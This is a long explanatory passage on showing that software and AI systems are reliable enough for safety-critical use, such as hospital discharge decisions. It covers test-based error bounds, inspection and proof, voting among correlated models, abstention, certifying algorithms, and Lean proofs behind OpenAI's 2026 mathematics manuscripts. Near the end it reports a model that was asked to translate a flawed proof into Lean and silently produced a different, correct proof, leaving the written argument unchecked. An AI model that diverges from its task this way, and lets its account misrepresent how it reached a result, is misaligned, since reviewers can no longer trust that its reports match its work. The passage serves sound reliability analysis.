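Some wrongly discharged patients go to a different hospital or die at home, so follow-up can miss these errors. If it finds only half of the wrong discharges, a clean record on 60,000 cases shows only that detectable errors are rarer than 1 in 20,000, and the bound on all errors is 1 in 10,000. The record puts no bound on any kind of error that follow-up can't find at all.

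A repair can introduce a new fault that earlier tests could not have detected. Littlewood therefore recommends treating repaired software as a new program and counting only the failure-free running since the last change. If the supplier updated the hospital's model every three months, the hospital would see only about 5,000 patients between updates and could never use new patients alone to show an error rate below about 1 in 1,700. Running stored records through each new version would help, provided the supplier had not used those records to train or correct it.

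### Inspection as evidence that there are no faults

When testing can't reach a target, inspection offers a different kind of claim: that the software has no faults of the dangerous kind, and so will never fail in that way. Bertolino and Strigini relate the two claims with a formula. If P is the probability that the software has no faults, and p is the chance of failure on each use if it does have some, then

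chance of no failure in T uses = P + (1 − P) × (1 − p)^T

Only the second term shrinks as T grows. The table gives the chance of no failure when P is zero. The first three rows use Bertolino and Strigini's examples, and the last applies the same formula to the hospital.

| System and period | Uses | Failure rate of 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection, 30 years | 60 | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
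| One type of airliner, 30 years | 3.6 million flights | almost 0 | 70% | 99.6% |
| One type of car, 10 years | 3 billion trips | almost 0 | almost 0 | 5% |
| Hospital, 10 years | 200,000 decisions | almost 0 | 98% | 99.98% |

Nobody could show by testing before the car went on sale that its failure rate was as low as one in a billion, and even that rate would leave only a 5% chance of no failure. But if the manufacturer were justified in being 90% sure that the software had no dangerous faults, the chance of no failure would be at least 90%, no matter how many trips people made.

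Bertolino and Strigini think such confidence is plausible in two situations. In the first, the program is extremely simple, such as a few lines that compare a sensor reading with a threshold, and people have checked it thoroughly. In the second, the claim covers only one kind of failure, and a formal proof, which shows mathematically that a program meets a written specification, rules that kind out.

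A proof can contain a mistake, and even a sound proof covers only what the specification includes. For example, a proof that a program adds up the hospital's points score correctly would not reveal the symptom missing from the card.

Development records are weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method of building software that has succeeded in all n of its past projects. An observer with no earlier opinion of the method should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the new product falls short. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, though there is no accepted way to measure the resemblance. And it assumes that someone has confirmed the ten successes, which nobody could have done if success means one failure in a billion hours.

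Design analysis can make both kinds of evidence easier to get. If engineers put the safety-critical functions in a small, separate part of the system, they have less to prove and can look specifically for dangerous failures rather than every departure from the specification.

### The "statistical" and "perfectionist" positions

Bertolino and Strigini name the two sides of a long dispute over what evidence a reliability claim needs. The "statistical" side requires statistical inference from realistic testing or use. The "perfectionist" side requires convincing signs that the software is free of defects, such as good development practice, document reviews, systematic testing and proofs.

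Littlewood and Strigini found that industry mostly followed the perfectionist position without admitting it. Standards for critical software prescribed ways to avoid defects and required little or no statistical evidence. The aviation guidelines of the time explicitly set no numerical requirement for software errors, because no method of estimating them was good enough. Littlewood and Strigini object that software is still held to a very demanding target but certified by methods that can't show it meets that target.

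In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini describe two opposite reactions. Some engineers they respect reject failure probabilities for design faults as a waste of effort and a temptation to self-deception. Others argue against changing the aviation guidelines because nobody can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini rightly reply that the first group wants better practices, and that "better" has to mean fewer accidents, which is a claim about frequency. An engineer who prefers proof to code review is predicting that proved programs will fail less often, and somebody could check this. The two complain that hardly anyone does. For instance, nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

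The safety record of airliners also gives the perfectionists a strong argument, because it is far better than any test could have shown in advance. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, calculates that if each of 100 critical systems on every airliner failed catastrophically once in 10,000 hours, roughly the best rate that testing can usually demonstrate, there would be about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number of airliner accidents from all causes was about 40 a year. Something other than testing must have made the software better than that, although the record doesn't show which practices were responsible.

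Bertolino and Strigini conclude that an assessor needs both kinds of evidence. An assessor who is 99% sure that a program is perfect still doesn't know how badly it would behave if it isn't. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system, for example, had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and one realistic test would have exposed it.

There have been several attempts to combine the evidence formally:

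- A Bayesian assessor can start with some probability that the failure rate is exactly zero, justified by inspection, and update it with test results. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results suggesting that this also makes an assessment much less sensitive to doubts about independent tests.
- Littlewood considers a complex system with a simple backup, as at Sizewell. If the backup has no faults, the two together never fail. If it has some, the assessor assumes the worst, that it fails whenever the main system does. The chance that both fail is then the main system's failure rate multiplied by the chance that the backup is imperfect. With 1 in 10,000 from testing and 1 in 100 from proof, the result is 1 in a million, which no test could have demonstrated directly. The multiplication assumes that the two are independent, which is more plausible here than assuming that two imperfect programs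 fail independently.
- Bishop counts on people to remove faults in service. If engineers have a 10% chance of correctly fixing a fault after each failure, that fault will cause ten failures on average. If 1 failure in 1,000 leads to an accident, the fault will cause 0.01 accidents over the life of the fleet, or about 0.02 if aircraft keep flying during a three-month repair.

Bishop's argument depends heavily on how often a failure does harm. In the hospital, one wrong discharge in ten does permanent harm, so a fault equally hard to fix would permanently harm one patient on average before it was removed. Bishop also acknowledges that the earliest users bear more of the risk, and that regulators did not accept this type of argument.

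All of these methods still require judgement about the input numbers. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a good development record followed by a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

### How much of this applies to learned models

This research concerns programs that people wrote to meet a requirement, but its statistical part applies almost unchanged to learned models because the 3/n bound uses only inputs and outputs. Counting a language model's errors is no harder than counting those of a points score, provided the tester runs the model as the hospital will use it, including any random variation between repeated runs.

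The immediate difficulty with most learned models is that they make enough errors for a test to find. If the sealed model makes 20 errors in its first 20,000 decisions, the hospital can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 29 in 20,000, a reliability of at least 99.85%. One year of careful follow-up is enough to establish this and to show that the model exceeds the limit of 1 error in 2,000 decisions. The shortage of evidence that Butler and Finelli describe begins only when a model is good enough to make just one error every few years.

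The perfectionist half applies poorly to learned models. Claiming that a program has no faults requires a definition of a fault, and the hospital has no complete specification of which patients need admission. If it had one, it could have programmed the rule and would hardly need a learned model. Doctors define the right answer case by case, sometimes only after seeing what happened to the patient. Large networks are also too opaque for people to check thoroughly.

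Proof is still possible for requirements that people can write down. The hospital could have ordinary software refuse to discharge anyone without a recorded temperature, and engineers could prove that it always does. That would eliminate one kind of error, but the software couldn't serve as Littlewood's fault-free backup, which would have to stop every wrong discharge the model might make.

Bishop's argument also weakens, because it assumes that engineers can find and remove a fault without adding others. Retraining a network to correct its handling of asthma patients may change its output for patients without asthma. By Littlewood's rule, the count of error-free cases would then go back to zero.

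Inspecting a learned model can still find particular faults, as the researchers did when they read the pneumonia model. Finding nothing is harder to interpret, because inspectors sometimes miss faults. The hospital could ask the supplier to measure how often this happens by training faults into copies of the model and giving the copies to inspectors who don't know what to look for. Suppose the inspectors find 80% of the planted faults, and the hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that the real model has a serious fault of a similar kind. If they inspect the real model and find nothing, that chance falls to about 17%. This is useful evidence, especially about kinds of patients too rare for the test to include, but without the 60,000 cases it is nowhere near enough to support a claim of 1 error in 20,000.

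## Ways to make outputs more reliable

If the hospital's system is 99% reliable and the supplier can't improve it, the hospital can still reduce the number of wrong outputs it acts on. It can run several systems and take the majority answer, let the system hand over patients when its confidence is low, or check each output before anyone acts on it. None of these methods requires reading the system's reasoning, so the hospital could try them on a sealed model.

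### Taking a vote

If three systems each make an error with probability p, and their errors are independent, then

chance that the majority is wrong = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

When p is 0.01, this comes to 0.000298, or about 6 errors in 20,000 decisions. The hospital's limit of one permanent harm allows 10 errors a year, so three systems together would meet a limit that each would far exceed alone.

Suppose that 0.2 percentage points of each system's 1% error rate come from failures that all three share. The vote can't remove these, and they cause 40 errors a year. The remaining 0.8 percentage points are independent and add about 4 more. The total is about 44, well over the limit, although only a fifth of each system's errors are shared.

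The hospital can estimate the overlap by running all three systems on the same old records and counting the patients they all get wrong. It should expect only two such patients in 1,000 records, so it needs far more records for a good estimate. The problem is worse for extremely reliable software. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

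Voting also increases errors on cases that each system usually gets wrong. If each of the three systems independently and wrongly sends home 60% of patients with a rare infection, a majority vote sends home about 65% of them.

The main cost is building or buying the extra systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates that N independent programs cost around N times as much as one, and notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Running one model three times is cheaper still, but it removes only the errors that vary from run to run. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates would underestimate the chance that they all fail.

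### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers call this method N-version programming when the voters are programs written by different people from one specification. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the method's central assumption. Students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the project with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. The researchers checked its results against those of a reference program they had already tested heavily.

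Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. Given the programs' individual failure rates, independent errors would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in two or more programs. One part of the task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot to check for 180. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all appeared in programs by students from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer's version had several of them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder,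 so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. Another possibility is that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones.

Voting would still have helped. The average version failed about 700 of the million tests. The published counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen versions would have failed together on about 37 tests on average, compared with about one if their errors had been independent. Voting would therefore have cut failures by a factor of nearly 20, whereas with independent errors the factor would have been more than 600.

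Critics attacked the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes it as a test of one aspect of N-version programming, the statistical independence of failures. This reading is right, since the original paper says that the result may not extend to other programs, and that the method may still work but be less reliable than the theory predicts. The versions were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines.

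### Language models that make the same mistakes

Companies train language models on overlapping text with similar methods, so the hospital has reason to expect shared failures even from rival suppliers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on large sets of test questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more correlated errors, so if the hospital picks the three best models on the market, they may fail on the same patients.

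*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. When several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

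The vote lost partly because of correlation and partly because the 15 included weaker models, whose votes counted as much as those of the stronger ones. Without correlation, a vote could easily overcome the weaker models' errors, since 15 independent models that were each right 80% of the time would produce a correct majority on more than 99% of questions. The paper concludes that better single models, or models that consult sources, will do more for reliability than consensus.

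Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The typical figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable when an event surprises everybody, and the human figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that three models that agree shouldn't be counted as three independent opinions.

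None of these studies involved patients, so the hospital can't use them to estimate the overlap among its own systems. If all its systems learned from records in which worried doctors ordered a second blood test, they might all depend on that test. The hospital can look for such a common cause without reading any model's reasoning, by asking each supplier where its training data came from.

### Handing over the doubtful cases

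When two programs disagree, a majority vote can't settle which is right, but the disagreement is still useful if the system can respond to it safely. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs ran side by side and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Backup procedures then allowed the aircraft to land safely. On part of the Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

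The hospital could use a doctor as its equivalent of the red signal, running two of the 99% reliable systems and having the doctor examine every patient on whom they disagree. If their errors were independent, the systems would disagree on about 396 patients a year and agree on a wrong output for about two. With the same 0.2 percentage points of shared failures as before, they would agree on a wrong output for about 41. Shared failures do the most damage here because the doctor only examines patients on whom the systems disagree.

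A single system can also hand over patients if it reports its confidence in each output and the hospital sets a threshold below which a doctor decides. Researchers call this abstention. The table compares two invented systems that are both 99% reliable when they decide every case. One gives lower confidence to most of its wrong outputs, while the other's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. Doctors are assumed to decide 3 in every 1,000 cases wrongly, the same rate as when they work alone.

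| Patients handed over | System's errors, informative confidence | Doctors' errors | Total errors | System's errors, uninformative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 3 | 83 | 190 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 6 | 46 | 180 |
| 4,000 | 16 | 12 | 28 | 160 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 30 | 34 | 100 |

Handing over a tenth of the patients removes four-fifths of the system's errors when its confidence is informative, but only a tenth when it is uninformative, which is no better than choosing patients at random. The benefit depends on discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates correct outputs from errors, and most of the AI agents tested on the airline tasks had little or none.

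Total errors are lowest when the system hands over about a fifth of the patients. Beyond that point, doctors take on easy cases that the system handles better. Handing over another 6,000 patients removes 12 of the system's errors but adds 18 by doctors. The best share to hand over also depends on how hard the doubtful cases are for doctors. If doctors got 1 in 100 of them wrong, handing over 4,000 patients would result in 56 total errors rather than 28.

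The main drawback is the demand on doctors' time. At forty minutes each, 4,000 examinations a year take more than seven hours a day. Nobody has to read the system's reasoning, because the doctor examines the patient instead.

Abstention fails when the system is confidently wrong. The hospital sets the threshold using past patients, so if much older patients start to arrive, the system may make more errors without becoming less confident. The hospital should also test the threshold on records it didn't use to choose it, since a threshold will look better on the records it was chosen to suit than on new ones.

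Abstention also complicates the definition of reliability. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the case to a person. This seems right for a single patient, but by that definition a system that referred everybody would be perfectly reliable and useless. Suppliers should therefore state the share of cases their system answers alongside its error rate on those cases. A supplier could truthfully advertise the first system in the table as 99.9% reliable on the 16,000 patients it does not refer.

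### Answers that come with evidence

For some problems, a certifying algorithm removes the need to trust the program that produces an answer. It returns each answer with evidence, which a person or a much simpler program checks before anyone uses the answer.

A certifying algorithm returns evidence with each answer so that a user can check it. Suppose a program has to divide infectious patients between two wards so that nobody shares a ward with someone who could infect them. If this is possible, the program lists who goes where, and a nurse can check that each dangerous pair is separated. If it is impossible, the nurse could check a bare "no" only by solving the problem again, so the program also returns a ring with an odd number of patients in which no two neighbours can safely share a ward. With five in the ring, the nurse has to alternate between wards, which puts the fifth patient in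 ward 1 with the first, who is also their neighbour. A theorem guarantees that such a ring exists whenever the division is impossible, so a correct program can always produce one.

The check rejects wrong answers but doesn't make the program right more often. The reliability of the answers people use therefore depends on the checker, which is short enough to test and read thoroughly, and the program that finds the answers could be a network whose reasoning no one can inspect.

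A system that often fails can still be useful if a dependable check catches its failures. If it succeeds on only 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts will include at least one success 99.5% of the time, and the checker will pick it out. The failed attempts use computing time, but the checker rejects them before anyone acts on them.

The method takes some design effort, because someone has to find a form of evidence that is both sufficient and easy to check. For some problems nobody knows of one, and for others the evidence is too long to be practical.

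### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematical proof is meant to be evidence that anyone can check, but readers miss mistakes. Under the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Alfred Kempe published a short proof of it in 1879, and although every line was open to inspection, mathematicians accepted the proof for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

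In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four color theorem. A computer had worked through more than a thousand configurations of regions, far more than anyone could check by hand, and some mathematicians were uneasy about relying on it. In 2005, Georges Gonthier announced a version in Coq, a proof assistant. The author writes every step in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the rules. People who trust the kernel and understand the theorem's statement can accept Gonthier's result without trusting him or reading his proof.

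Lean is a newer proof assistant that mathematicians and AI companies now use widely. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists ways in which a file that passes Lean's checks can still prove less than it seems to. The author may have added an axiom, which assumes something instead of proving it. A placeholder called "sorry" may stand in for a missing proof. Some commands hand part of the checking to a much larger program, which people then have to trust too. A reader can look for all of these without following the mathematics.

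### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written, according to its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. Even if every result is right, the model made progress on only about 9% of the problems. That low rate doesn't make a result with a sound formal proof any less reliable.

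Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI acknowledged that results without one could contain errors.

The first corrections came within a day. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, mostly to repair proofs or clarify their claims. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. A complete Lean proof would have exposed an error like this before publication, because the faulty step would have failed the check.

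Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (29 November 2026) still puts the share with formal proofs at about 42% and mentions the same three withdrawals. It quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that Lean has not checked.

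Three withdrawals out of 722 put the error rate at 0.4% at least, since people find errors only where they look. Infobae reports that one mathematician could not understand the manuscript on a favourite problem of his, and that another said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them. Human reading is a slow and unreliable way to screen hundreds of manuscripts like these, so the formal proofs are more valuable, and the majority of manuscripts, which lack them, are harder to assess.

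### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

A proof assistant checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

A mismatch between a formal statement and what it is meant to say can be easy to miss. Suppose engineers want to prove that a drug pump's dose never exceeds the amount in the syringe. They use Lean to prove that the amount minus the dose is never less than zero, with both written as natural numbers of whole millilitres. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0 and the statement is true of every dose. Lean will accept the proof, but the pump may still try to deliver 5 millilitres from a syringe that holds 3.

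The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so people have much less to inspect. For the four-colour theorem, they can read the definitions of a map and a colouring while the kernel checks the thousands of steps in the proof. A subtle statement in advanced mathematics may depend on many definitions, in which case an expert needs to read it.

Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may not support the written proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a deliberately wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to translate this proof into Lean. The model instead produced a proof with the correct factors, which Lean accepted even though the written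 proof was wrong.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI had announced in September that solutions can break down in finite time, and published both a written proof and a Lean proof. In one step of the written proof, OpenAI claims a bound on a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean proof doesn't verify the written one, though they don't claim the written one is wrong.

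Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem is secure, but mathematicians who study the paper to learn why it is true are reading an argument that nobody has formally checked. The written proof is then much like a reasoning trace that gives good reasons for an answer the model reached in some other way.

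Sometimes outsiders have neither kind of proof. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in physics. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the proof is public, outsiders have only OpenAI's word and its record on earlier problems.

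### Which decisions allow such a check

An output can be checked this way if people can state exactly what would make it acceptable and the information needed is available before anyone acts on it. Railway signalling meets both conditions because engineers can define a conflict between two trains' routes, and software can look for one before the signal turns green. A plan for kidney exchanges also meets them because each donor must be compatible with a particular recipient, and the test results that determine this are already on file. If those results are accurate, the check can show that the plan is possible, but it doesn't show whether the plan is fair.

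Many other outputs have parts that someone can check. Pan and colleagues mention a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government that contained references to nonexistent works and an invented court quotation. Anyone could have looked these up before publication. But a report with genuine references can still reach the wrong conclusion, and no similar check would reveal that.

Bail decisions, hiring decisions and most diagnoses fail to meet one or both conditions. A decision to discharge a patient from the hospital also fails, because the right choice may depend on how an infection develops over the next two days. The hospital can check that the prescribed drugs are safe together, but that doesn't establish whether the patient should be discharged.

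The hospital could make the decision checkable by redefining an acceptable discharge as any discharge that follows the published chart of forty questions. A short program could then confirm that every output follows the chart. But following the chart means wrongly sending home 20 patients a year, and the program would approve all 20 discharges.
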